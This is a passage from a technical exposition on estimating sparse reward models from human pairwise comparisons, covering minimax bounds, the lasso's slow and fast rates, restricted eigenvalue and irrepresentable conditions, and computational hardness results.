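Raskutti and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proof for linear regression with Gaussian noise. Their list contains vectors with exactly $k$ entries of $+1$ or $-1$ in the original coordinates, so it is sparse whatever the features look like. The distances between the vectors now depend on the data instead. Let $\kappa_\ell^2$ and $\kappa_u^2$ be lower and upper limits on $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta/\|\theta\|_2^2$ over all vectors with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Their lower bound on the empirical error is then of order

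$$\frac{\kappa_\ell^2}{\kappa_u^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

The same list works for human choices, because the information in a choice is also at most a constant times the squared reward gap. The ratio in front of the bound weakens it. If some sparse combinations of features vary ten times as much in the data as others, the guaranteed minimum error is ten times smaller.

A lower bound on the empirical error does need some condition of this kind. Raskutti and colleagues give the extreme example of a dataset in which all the features are identical. In a reward model, this would be like having 2,048 copies of response length. The reward then depends only on the sum of the weights, so there is a single number to estimate and the error is of order $1/n$, with no $k$ and no logarithm. (Yao and colleagues' condition on the rank excludes this particular case.)

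Correlation has the opposite effect on the error in the weights. In the example with identical features, nobody can tell which copy carries the weight, so the worst-case error in the weights is unbounded if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Lower bounds on this error therefore don't need a condition on correlations. *How well can we estimate a sparse vector?* (2011) proves one for linear regression that holds for every set of features and every estimator. A similar bound in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) depends on the features only through the sum of their squared values over the dataset.

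The upper bound on a reward model's empirical error therefore holds even when features are correlated. Correlation can make the reward gaps in the data easier to estimate than the rate implies, but it can also make it harder to tell which features produced them.

### What the published constants allow

In full, the upper bound of Yao and colleagues says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

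$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\ \le\ \frac{24\,\omega^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{k\ln(d/k)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\omega$ bounds the size of the noise terms $v_i$, and $\gamma$ is half the minimum curvature, or half the $\gamma$ used in the derivations above. For Bradley–Terry with $B=L=\sigma=1$, $\omega=0.73$ and $\gamma=0.10$, so the factor in front is about 1,280. Larger features or weights would increase it.

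At 5,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the empirical error is 24. Under the same limits, no reward gap can exceed 1 in size, so the estimated and true gaps can't differ by more than 2 and the empirical error can't exceed 4. The theorem doesn't improve on that limit of 4 until $n$ is about 30,000. The all-zero estimate already guarantees an error of at most 1, and the theorem's bound doesn't fall below 1 until $n$ is about 122,000.

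The constant is also too large to show any benefit from sparsity in this example. The theorem for the sparse estimator gives a bound of $122{,}000/n$, while the earlier bound on the expected error of unrestricted maximum likelihood is about $53{,}000/n$, which is smaller at every sample size.

Much of the excess arises because Yao and colleagues round up at the end of the proof to get a simple formula. Their expression before rounding is about five times smaller. They also allow each noise term $v_i$ to lie anywhere between $-\omega$ and $\omega$, but under Bradley–Terry its two possible values are only 1 apart. The version derived above uses this fact and comes to about $10{,}500/n$, a fifth of the unrestricted bound. This improvement is still much smaller than the factor of 22 in the bare rates.

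The lower bound is just as loose, with a constant of $1/(1024\,\zeta)$, or about 0.003, in the proof. At 10,000 comparisons, where both theorems can apply, they place the worst-case error between 0.00002 and 12. The theorems show how the error scales with $k$, $d$ and $n$, but their bounds are too far apart to work out how many comparisons a developer should buy.

As an idealised case, suppose the features are uncorrelated, each has a mean square of 1 in the compared pairs, and preferences are weak. The noise in each weight then has a variance of about $4/n$, or a standard deviation of 0.028 in the running example. *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* places the worst case at non-zero weights of about $\sqrt{2\ln(d/k)}$ standard deviations, which is 0.086 here. Much larger weights are easy to distinguish from the noise, and missing much smaller ones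 adds little error.

Missing all twenty weights of that size would give an error of $20\times0.086^2\approx0.15$, compared with $4d/n\approx1.6$ without sparsity and $4k/n=0.016$ with a known support. On this estimate, sparsity reduces the worst-case error by a factor of about 11, although the approximations are rough at only 5,000 comparisons. When preferences are this weak, setting every weight to zero does just as well. The sparse estimator does better when preferences are stronger, because the error of the all-zero vector keeps growing as they strengthen.

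### Why one-bit answers give the same rate

The error is of order $k\log(d/k)/n$, the same as in sparse linear regression, even though a comparison gives only one of two answers while a regression observation gives the true value plus some noise.

The proof of the upper bound shows why. It uses the labels only through the spread of the noise terms $v_i$ and the curvature of the loss. For a nearly even choice, the variance of $v_i$ and the curvature are both about 1/4, so the answer is as informative as a numerical reading of the reward gap with a noise variance of $\frac14/(\frac14)^2=4$. Since the gap is at most 1 and the standard error is 2, such a reading is mostly noise and, like the answer, carries very little information, even if it has many digits.

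A labeller's choice reveals only which of the two noisy utilities in the random utility model is larger, so it carries less information about the true reward gap than the difference between the utilities would. Fisher information determines how precisely a large sample can estimate the gap. The choice provides 75% of the Fisher information in the full difference when the true gap is 0, 59% when it is 1 and 14% when it is 3. If the reward gap is bounded, the loss is therefore at most a constant factor, and rates of convergence omit constant factors.

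The constant still matters in practice. If labellers could rate the gap directly with a standard error of 0.5, each rating would give about as much information as 16 comparisons.

Engineers study a closely related problem, one-bit compressed sensing, in which a device records only the signs of its measurements and an algorithm reconstructs a sparse signal from them. Plan and Vershynin (2012) proved in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* that on the order of $k\log(2d/k)$ bits are enough to estimate the direction of a $k$-sparse vector to a fixed accuracy. Their method finds the weights that agree most closely with the signs, subject to limits on the weight vector's length and on the sum of its entries' absolute values. It doesn't require knowing the function $F$ that links reward gaps to choices, so it would work without change for both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller.

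The result also holds when the labels are very noisy. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the required sample grows in proportion to $1/(p-\frac12)^2$, so lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6 requires 16 times as many answers. Plan and Vershynin conclude that "essentially nothing is lost by quantizing to a single bit", because when Gaussian noise is added before the device records the sign, the error bound matches the best possible error for full numerical measurements, up to a constant.

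Their guarantee is weaker than the one for the $\ell_0$-constrained estimator in one respect. The squared error falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many answers instead of twice as many. This is partly because they allow vectors that are only approximately sparse, which are harder to estimate. For exactly sparse logistic regression with weights of bounded length, they cite a result by Negahban and colleagues in which the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it does in the theorem of Yao and colleagues.

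Plan and Vershynin also assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and some such assumption is necessary when the labels have no noise. Suppose each of two features differs by either $+1$ or $-1$ between responses, and a labeller always picks the response with the higher reward. With weights of $(1,0.4)$, the second feature can never outweigh the first, so the labeller makes the same choices as with weights of $(1,0)$, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two.

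Under Bradley–Terry the two labellers would behave differently. In every pair, the first would have a 73% chance of choosing the response that is better on the first feature. The second would have an 80% chance of choosing that response when it is also better on the other feature, and a 65% chance when it is worse. With enough comparisons, an analyst could recover the weight of 0.4 from those frequencies, which is possible only because people's choices are partly random.

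## Can a practical algorithm reach that rate?

The $\ell_0$-constrained estimator searches every support, which in the running example would take more than $10^{21}$ times the age of the universe, even at a billion models per second. A better search algorithm may not help in the worst case. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) concludes that, under popular conjectures in complexity theory, no algorithm for the linear-regression version of the problem beats brute force on every dataset.

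The difficulty comes from the constraint on the number of non-zero weights. The vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ have one non-zero weight each, but their midpoint $(1,1)$ has two, so the sparse vectors don't form a convex set. A search that improves the weights step by step can end at a set of non-zero weights that no small change improves, even though a very different set fits better.

The $\ell_1$-regularised estimator drops the constraint and penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead:

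$$\hat\theta\in\arg\min_{\|\theta\|_2\le B}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\beta\|\theta\|_1,\qquad \|\theta\|_1=\sum_{j=1}^d|\theta_j|.$$

The loss and the penalty are both convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and standard methods such as coordinate descent find one quickly. The analyst has to choose $\beta$ but doesn't need to know $k$. Statisticians call the linear-regression version the lasso.

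### Why the penalty produces exact zeros

Take two features, accuracy and warmth, that are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1 in the compared pairs. If preferences are weak, the curvature of the loss is about 1/4, so the loss rises by one eighth of the squared distance from the unpenalised estimate $z$. Each weight then solves its own small problem:

$$\min_{\theta_j}\ \tfrac18(\theta_j-z_j)^2+\beta|\theta_j|\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\hat\theta_j=\operatorname{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j|-4\beta,\,0).$$

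This rule is called soft thresholding. Suppose the unpenalised estimates are 1.9 for accuracy and 0.15 for warmth, and $\beta=0.05$. The threshold is 0.2, so the weight on accuracy falls to 1.7 and the weight on warmth becomes exactly zero. A penalty on the squared weights, $\beta\theta_j^2$, would instead divide both estimates by 1.4, giving 1.36 and 0.11.

The two penalties differ in how much they add for a very small weight. Moving a weight from zero to a small value $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the slope of the loss. The absolute-value penalty adds $\beta\varepsilon$, which outweighs that reduction if the slope is less than $\beta$. The squared penalty adds only $\beta\varepsilon^2$, which is less than any reduction proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The same comparison applies when features are correlated, so a weight can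 stay at zero as long as the slope of the loss in its direction is no larger than $\beta$.

The method also shrank the weight on accuracy by 0.2, although that weight was far from zero. This bias accounts for most of the estimator's error in the calculations below.

### The slow rate

Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for the estimator, and both proofs start from the comparison used for maximum likelihood. The fitted weights minimise the penalised loss, so they score at least as well on it as the true weights do. Take $\sigma=1$, and suppose again that no permitted weights produce a reward gap larger than $M$ in the compared pairs, so the curvature is at least $\gamma$. With $g$ for the gradient at the true weights and $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$,

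$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ -\langle g,\Delta\rangle+\beta\left(\|\theta^*\|_1-\|\hat\theta\|_1\right).$$

Without a penalty, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounded the noise term $-\langle g,\Delta\rangle$ by adding up the squares of all $d$ components of the gradient. Hölder's inequality uses only the largest component, $\|g\|_\infty$:

$$-\langle g,\Delta\rangle\ \le\ \|g\|_\infty\|\Delta\|_1\ \le\ \|g\|_\infty\left(\|\hat\theta\|_1+\|\theta^*\|_1\right).$$

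If $\beta$ is at least $\|g\|_\infty$, the penalty on $\hat\theta$ outweighs the noise multiplied by $\|\hat\theta\|_1$, and only the true weights remain:

$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ \frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta^*\|_1.$$

How large does $\beta$ have to be? Each component of $g$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero. Let $H^2$ be the largest diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the $d$ features, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

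$$\|g\|_\infty\ \le\ H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the running example with $H=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.034. The sum of $d$ squared noise terms grows in proportion to $d$, but the largest of them grows only with the logarithm of $d$. This is why a penalised fit can tolerate thousands of irrelevant features.

A vector with $k$ non-zero entries and length at most $B$ has $\|\theta^*\|_1\le B\sqrt k$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is called the slow rate. The guarantee holds however the features correlate, and it doesn't require exact zeros. A reward with a thousand tiny weights has the same guarantee as one with a few large weights if the absolute weights have the same sum.

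Because the slow rate contains a square root, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1 in a reward gap) takes about 1.5 million comparisons, while unrestricted maximum likelihood needs about 205,000. The slow rate is below $d/n$, the rate for unrestricted maximum likelihood, only up to about 27,500 comparisons. At 5,000 comparisons, the slow rate is 0.17 and $d/n$ is 0.41.

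### The fast rate

A better guarantee comes from doubling the penalty and looking more closely at where the error can lie. Let $\beta\ge2\|g\|_\infty$, and let $S$ be the true support. The true weights are zero outside $S$, so

$$\|\theta^*\|_1-\|\hat\theta\|_1\ \le\ \|\Delta_S\|_1-\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1,$$

where $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_{S^c}$ are the errors on the relevant and the irrelevant features. The noise term is now at most $\frac\beta2(\|\Delta_S\|_1+\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1)$. Putting both into the first inequality of the previous proof gives

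$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ \frac{3\beta}{2}\|\Delta_S\|_1-\frac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1.$$

The left side can't be negative, so

$$\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1\ \le\ 3\,\|\Delta_S\|_1.$$

The vectors that satisfy this inequality form a cone. In the running example, the total error on the 2,028 irrelevant features is at most three times the total error on the twenty relevant ones. The estimate may still have more than twenty non-zero weights, but its error can't spread evenly over the hidden layer.

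The restricted eigenvalue condition applies to exactly these vectors. It requires a constant $\kappa>0$ such that $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ge\kappa\|\Delta\|_2^2$ for every vector in the cone of any support with at most $k$ features, which means that the data can distinguish weight vectors whose difference is concentrated on few features. Dropping the negative term and using $\|\Delta_S\|_1\le\sqrt k\,\|\Delta\|_2$, we get

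$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ \frac{3\beta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{\kappa}}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ \frac{9\beta^2k}{\gamma^2\kappa}.$$

The slow bound was proportional to $\beta$, and this one is proportional to $\beta^2$. With $\beta$ at twice the noise bound, it becomes

$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ \frac{18}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{H^2}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{k\ln(2d/\delta)}{n},$$

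so the error is of order $k\log d/n$. Dividing by $\kappa$ once more bounds the squared error in the weights themselves, about which the slow rate gives no information.

At the fast rate, the running example needs about 15,000 comparisons for an error of 0.01, a hundredth of the number at the slow rate. The $\ell_0$-constrained estimator would need 9,300, because its rate depends on $\ln(d/k)=4.6$ instead of $\ln d=7.6$.

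The published theorem needs some repair. Yao and colleagues set $\kappa=\frac12$ and treat the largest length of a feature difference, $L$, as a fixed constant. A vector with a single non-zero weight lies in one of the cones, so their condition makes every diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ at least $\frac12$. These entries add up to the mean squared length of the feature differences, so $L$ must be at least $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 32 in the running example. With $B=1$, their assumptions then allow reward gaps of up to 32, where the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss is about $10^{-14}$ and the bound is too loose to be useful. The derivation above avoids this problem by limiting the reward gaps directly, which can be done with a convex constraint on the weights.

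Their proof also uses a stronger assumption than the theorem states, namely that each entry of $\Sigma$ is within $1/(32k)$ of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. The proof uses this only to control the size of the features, which $H$ controls here.

### How large should the penalty be?

Both proofs set $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, because the noise in the gradient shrinks at that rate. The proofs are much less useful for choosing the constant. For the running example with $H=1$, the fast-rate derivation gives $\beta=0.067$ and the formula in the published theorem gives 0.14. If preferences are weak and the features uncorrelated, these values of $\beta$ correspond to soft thresholds of 0.27 and 0.56, while the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of only 0.028.

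In that idealised case we can work out the error directly. A threshold of $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}\approx4.1$ standard deviations, or 0.115, removes nearly all the irrelevant features, and it corresponds to $\beta=0.029$. If the twenty relevant weights are well above the threshold, each shrinks by 0.115 and keeps its own noise, for a total error of

$$20\times(0.115^2+0.028^2)\approx0.28.$$

Unrestricted maximum likelihood has an error of about 1.6 in the same case, nearly six times as large. The general bound can't show this advantage, because even with $\kappa=H=1$ it is about $105{,}000/n$ for reward gaps of up to 1, twice the $53{,}000/n$ for the expected error without a penalty.

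Yao and colleagues searched for the best $\beta$ by experiment, with $d=100$, $\sigma=0.1$ and sample sizes from 10 to 100,000, repeating each experiment 20 times. When they plotted the error against $\beta$ and $n$ on logarithmic scales, the lowest errors lay along a line of slope $-\frac12$, as the theory predicts. They judged each $\beta$ by how far the estimated weights were from the true ones. A developer doesn't know the true weights, so they would have to try several values of $\beta$ and keep the one whose fitted model best predicts held-out comparisons.

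The penalty also depends on units. If length is measured in hundreds of words instead of words, its weight becomes a hundred times larger, and so does the penalty on it. Analysts therefore usually rescale the features to a common scale before fitting.

### A test with known weights

Yao and colleagues compared the penalised and unpenalised estimators on artificial data, again with $d=100$ and 20 repetitions. They chose $k$ features at random, drew their weights from a normal distribution and scaled the weight vector to length 1. They drew every feature of every response independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and generated the labels from the Bradley–Terry model.

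One experiment varied the proportion of relevant features, $k/d$, and another varied the sample size. The penalised estimator's advantage grew as $k/d$ fell. The estimator also had lower error across the sample sizes tested, most clearly when there were few comparisons. We would expect this if the variance from irrelevant features is the main problem, since that variance is largest when $n$ is small relative to $d$.

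The test conditions are favourable. The labels come from the assumed model, the true weights contain exact zeros, and the features are independent. In large samples, independence makes the Gram matrix close to a multiple of the identity once the features are rescaled, so the restricted eigenvalue condition holds. The comparison also leaves out a penalty on the squared weights, which would reduce overfitting without selecting any features. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from sparsity and how much from simply shrinking the weights.

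### From log d to log(d/k)

Bellec, Lecué and Tsybakov (2016), in *Slope meets Lasso*, showed that a fast algorithm can close the remaining gap between $k\log d/n$ and the minimax rate in linear regression. The lasso reaches $k\log(d/k)/n$ under a restricted eigenvalue condition if the penalty is of order $\sqrt{\log(d/k)/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log d/n}$.

The proof of the fast rate can't use a penalty this small, because it requires $\beta$ to exceed the noise in every component of the gradient. But letting the noise exceed $\beta$ in a few components adds little error. In the idealised running example, the smaller penalty lowers the threshold from 4.1 to $\sqrt{2\ln(d/k)}\approx3.0$ standard deviations. About five irrelevant features then get nonzero weights, but soft thresholding keeps those weights so small that they add less than 0.001 to the error. The relevant weights shrink by 0.086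 instead of 0.115, and the total error falls from 0.28 to 0.16.

This choice of penalty depends on $k$, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Bellec and colleagues propose either estimating $k$ from the data, in a way that is unlikely to exceed the true value, or using an estimator called Slope. Slope sorts the weights by size and penalises the $j$th largest in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(2d/j)/n}$. With $d=2{,}048$, the penalty on the twentieth-largest weight is 80% of the penalty on the largest, and the penalty on the smallest is 29% of it. Computing Slope is still a convex problem, and it reaches the minimax rate without knowing $k$, under a slightly stronger condition on the features.

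They also showed that the penalty doesn't have to depend on the failure probability $\delta$. In the derivation above, higher confidence requires a larger $\beta$, and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is multiplied by $k$. (The theorem of Yao and colleagues omits this $k$, but their proof includes it.) Bellec and colleagues obtain a bound for the lasso in which $\ln(1/\delta)$ is a separate term, not multiplied by $k$.

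Their theorems cover numerical labels with Gaussian or similarly well-behaved noise. The noise terms in a Bradley–Terry gradient are bounded, so the part of the argument about noise should also apply to comparisons, with $\gamma$ providing the curvature. Yao and colleagues cite the result but prove only the $\log d$ version for their own estimator.

### When the choice model is unknown

Using the loss $\mathcal{L}$ requires knowing the function $F$ that links reward gaps to choices. *Single Index Bandits* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem without that requirement. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a noisy reward for it. Here the expected reward is $f(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$, where $f$ is unknown and only $s$ of the weights in $\theta^*$ are non-zero.

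Their estimator uses the distribution of the features instead of $f$. If $p$ is the density of $x$ and $S(x)=-\nabla\log p(x)$, Stein's identity implies that the average of $y\,S(x)$, where $y$ is the observed reward, is proportional to $\theta^*$. For features with a standard normal distribution, $S(x)$ is $x$. Kang and colleagues average this quantity over the data, cutting off extreme values, and add an $\ell_1$ penalty. The rest of their objective is a plain sum of squares, so soft thresholding the averages gives the solution in a single pass through the data.

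With a penalty of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, the squared error in the weights is of order $s\log d/n$, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $s$. The guarantee applies to $\theta^*$ multiplied by an unknown constant, so the algorithm recovers the direction of the weights but not their scale.

A human choice coded as $+1$ or $-1$ has the same form, where $f=2F-1$ and $x$ is the difference in features, although Kang and colleagues analyse scalar rewards. The density $p$ is a larger obstacle for reward models, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of a language model's hidden activations, and estimating that distribution in 2,048 dimensions is harder than the original problem.

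### Could a better algorithm do without the condition?

The $\ell_0$-constrained estimator reaches its rate however the features correlate, while the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator needs the restricted eigenvalue condition for the fast rate. Without that condition, the $\ell_1$ penalty can favour the wrong features. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be uncorrelated features with a mean square of 1, and let the true reward be $\frac12a+\frac12b$. Let a third feature be $c=(a+b)/\sqrt2+e$, where $e$ is a small independent error. A weight of 0.71 on $c$ alone reproduces the reward almost perfectly, with a penalty of only $0.71\beta$, compared with $\beta$ for the true weights.

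If preferences are weak and $e$ has a mean square of about $2.3\beta$, the penalised fit moves all the weight to $c$. The empirical error is then about $1.2\beta$, which shrinks only as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. If the features stayed the same as $n$ grew, $\beta$ would eventually become small enough for the fit to return to $a$ and $b$, so the error stays at the slow rate only if $c$ is a closer copy in larger datasets. The fast-rate theorem doesn't apply with a fixed $\kappa$ because $c$ is barely distinguishable from its ingredients in the data, which makes $\kappa$ at most about $1.2\beta$.

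Foygel and Srebro constructed a dataset of this general kind, with two relevant features that each have a weight of $\frac12$, and proved that the lasso's error on it is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every choice of penalty. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?*, point out that a lasso with different penalties for different features achieves the fast rate on that dataset. But they also prove that for any penalty that adds up a separate term for each weight, there is some dataset on which the error is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$. This covers weighted versions of the lasso, the squared penalty, and popular non-convex penalties designed to shrink large weights less. For the non-convex penalties, the theorem guarantees only that a bad local minimum exists, but they show separately that common descent methods with random starting points typically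 end at a bad one.

*Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) shows that, for some datasets with a small restricted eigenvalue, the error of every polynomial-time algorithm that returns a $k$-sparse vector exceeds the minimax rate by a factor that grows without limit as the restricted eigenvalue shrinks. The result assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory ($\mathbf{NP}\not\subset\mathbf{P/poly}$). A version of the lasso that keeps only the $k$ largest weights nearly matches this lower bound.

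The proof encodes a known hard problem in the features. Given a list of three-element subsets of a set with $3k$ elements, the task is to choose $k$ subsets that cover the whole set. Each feature stands for one subset, so an accurate estimate with $k$ non-zero weights would identify a cover. The theorem doesn't apply to estimates with many non-zero weights, because they wouldn't identify one. This exception matters for reward models because they need accurate reward gaps but don't need a short list of features. The ordinary lasso, whose estimates may have more than $k$ non-zero weights, can do better than the lower bound for sparse estimates when the restricted eigenvalue is extremely small.

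Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024) study how many samples estimates of this kind need in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*. With unlimited computing time, order $k\log(d/k)$ samples are enough for a non-trivial prediction error. Without further assumptions, every known polynomial-time method needs order $d$ samples. They show that an efficient method for this problem could also solve a version of sparse principal component analysis for which researchers widely believe efficient methods need at least order $k^2$ samples. In the running example, $k^2$ is 400, which lies between $k\ln(d/k)=93$ and $d=2{,}048$. Their evidence therefore doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that needs far fewer than $d$ samples on every dataset, but nobody has found one.

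These results are about linear regression, but they carry over to at least one model of human choice. Under Thurstone–Mosteller, a choice is the sign of a sum, the reward gap plus Gaussian noise. In linear regression we observe the sum itself, so we could keep only its sign and run an algorithm designed for choices. If an efficient algorithm reached the fast rate from choices on every dataset, it would therefore also reach it for linear regression, up to constants, as long as the reward gaps were bounded.

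All of these arguments except the sparse-PCA reduction depend on datasets constructed to be difficult, and real features may be easier to work with. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (2024) constructs a distribution of problems with strongly correlated features and shows that solving typical ones efficiently would also solve lattice problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. This suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to a few contrived cases. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) places no condition on the features but assumes that the set of relevant ones is random. Hard cases then arise only when the relevant features happen to match the correlations in the data in an unlucky way. But labellers don't choose what they care about at random, and a feature such as length may both matter to them and correlate with many others.

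## What must be true of the comparison data?

Correlation between features harms some uses of a reward model more than others. Predicting reward gaps on pairs like those in the dataset doesn't require knowing which of two correlated features labellers respond to. This knowledge is needed to estimate the weights, which matters because new responses may not have the same correlation. Support recovery, which would let a developer identify the features labellers care about, is harder still because it requires a weight of exactly zero on every irrelevant feature and a nonzero weight on every relevant one.

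### Predicting reward gaps

The slow rate holds however the features correlate, but the fast rate of the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator relies on the restricted eigenvalue condition. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, formalised it for linear regression. For the lasso, their condition is equivalent to

$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \ \min_{\Delta\ne0,\ \|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1\le3\|\Delta_S\|_1}\ \frac{\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta}{\|\Delta_S\|_2^2}\ >\ 0.$$

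This minimum would be the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ if $\Delta$ were not restricted to the cone and the denominator used the whole of $\Delta$. That eigenvalue is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than features. The restricted condition can still hold in that case if every direction the comparisons don't cover spreads over many features and so lies outside the cone.

The denominator contains only the error on the relevant features, which is enough to bound the empirical error and the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. To bound the squared error in the weights, Bickel and colleagues use a stronger condition whose denominator also includes the largest errors on irrelevant features. Yao and colleagues put the whole error vector in the denominator, so they assume more than is needed to bound the empirical error.

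Nobody can check the condition by going through every support, so theorists look for simpler properties that imply it. One is incoherence, which requires $\Sigma$ to be close to the identity matrix in every entry. If no entry is off by more than $\varepsilon$, then for any $\Delta$ in the cone,

$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta\ \ge\ \|\Delta\|_2^2-\varepsilon\|\Delta\|_1^2\ \ge\ (1-16\,\varepsilon k)\,\|\Delta\|_2^2,$$

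because the cone inequality gives $\|\Delta\|_1\le4\|\Delta_S\|_1\le4\sqrt k\,\|\Delta\|_2$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/(32k)$ makes the last factor $\frac12$, which explains the two constants that Yao and colleagues use.

This form of incoherence is demanding. For $k=20$, it allows correlations of at most $1/640$, or 0.0016. Even if the 2,048 features are independent, each of the 2.1 million correlations between them has a standard deviation of 0.014 in a sample of 5,000 pairs, and the largest will be about 0.07. Chance correlations alone would violate the condition in any dataset with fewer than about 10 million comparisons. The proof of the fast rate in Yao and colleagues uses this condition, so it covers no dataset of realistic size with $k=20$ and $d=2{,}048$.

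The restricted eigenvalue condition holds with far fewer pairs, because chance correlations mostly cancel when many of them add up. *Restricted Eigenvalue Conditions on Subgaussian Random Matrices* (2009) studies the condition for random features with tails no heavier than Gaussian ones. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu proved in 2010 that for Gaussian features a sample of order $k\log d$ is enough if the population covariance matrix satisfies the condition. So the features may be correlated, as long as the correlations don't hide a difference concentrated on a few features.

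Bickel and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that doesn't limit correlations directly. It compares the mean squares of weighted sums of features, where each weight vector has length 1. For $k=20$, the restricted eigenvalue condition holds if the largest mean square among all such sums of up to 381 features is at most twice the smallest.

### Estimating the weights

If two different $k$-sparse weight vectors produce the same reward gap in every compared pair, the comparisons cannot determine which is correct. The restricted eigenvalue condition rules this out. The difference between two distinct $k$-sparse vectors has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, which we can split into two groups of at most $k$. Let $S$ be the group with the larger sum of absolute values. The sum outside $S$ is then no larger than the sum inside, so the difference lies in the cone, and the condition guarantees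 that the two vectors produce different reward gaps in at least one compared pair.

In practice, features are more likely to be hard to separate than impossible to separate. Suppose length and detail each have a mean square of 1 in the compared pairs and a correlation of 0.98. Their part of the Gram matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.98\\0.98&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 1.98 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 0.02 in the direction $(1,-1)$. Almost all the variation comes from pairs in which one response is both longer and more detailed. The direction that tells the two features apart has a variance of 0.02, compared with 1 if they were uncorrelated, so estimating the difference between their weights takes 50 times as much data.

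With weak preferences and 5,000 comparisons, the estimated gap between a response and one that is a unit shorter and a unit less detailed has a standard error of about 0.03. If the second response is a unit shorter but a unit *more* detailed, the standard error is 0.28. Reducing that error to 0.04, the value for uncorrelated features, would take 250,000 comparisons.

Correlation between features hardly affects the empirical error. Each direction contributes its variance $\lambda$ times the squared error of the estimate in that direction, which is $4/(n\lambda)$ for maximum likelihood. The variance cancels, so each direction contributes $4/n$ regardless of the correlation. A reward model could therefore predict choices very well on held-out pairs from the same source without identifying whether labellers like length or detail.

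When two features are perfectly correlated, the data has zero variance in the direction that separates them, and no amount of such data helps. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward that depends only on colour fits the labels perfectly, but a robot using it will choose a small red box over a large blue one.

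### Finding the relevant features

For support recovery, an analyst using the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator also has to consider how irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones. Zhao and Yu named the main requirement the irrepresentable condition in 2006, and showed that it is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the correct features in large samples. For a true support $S$, it requires

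$$\max_{j\notin S}\ \left|\,\Sigma_{jS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\theta^*_S)\right|\ <\ 1.$$

The quantity inside the bars comes from a linear regression that predicts an irrelevant feature $j$ from the relevant features. It is the sum of the regression coefficients, with the sign reversed for any coefficient whose feature has a negative reward weight.

Suppose labellers like accuracy, clarity and completeness but don't care about formality. The first three features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, and formality has a correlation of 0.4 with each of them. Regressing formality on the three then gives coefficients of 0.4 each, and their sum of 1.2 breaks the condition.

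The penalty causes the failure by shrinking the three relevant weights until the slope of the loss along each of them equals $\beta$, which leaves some of the reward from each feature unexplained. Formality correlates with all three unexplained parts, so the slope along its weight is $3\times0.4\beta=1.2\beta$. A weight stays at zero only if its slope is at most $\beta$, so formality gets a positive weight that stands in for the reward the penalty removed.

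With weak preferences and no noise, the weight on formality is about $1.5\beta$. More data allows a smaller $\beta$, but the weight stays positive for any $\beta > 0$, so the estimated support stays wrong. Setting $\beta$ to zero doesn't help, because noise in a finite dataset would give every feature a nonzero weight.

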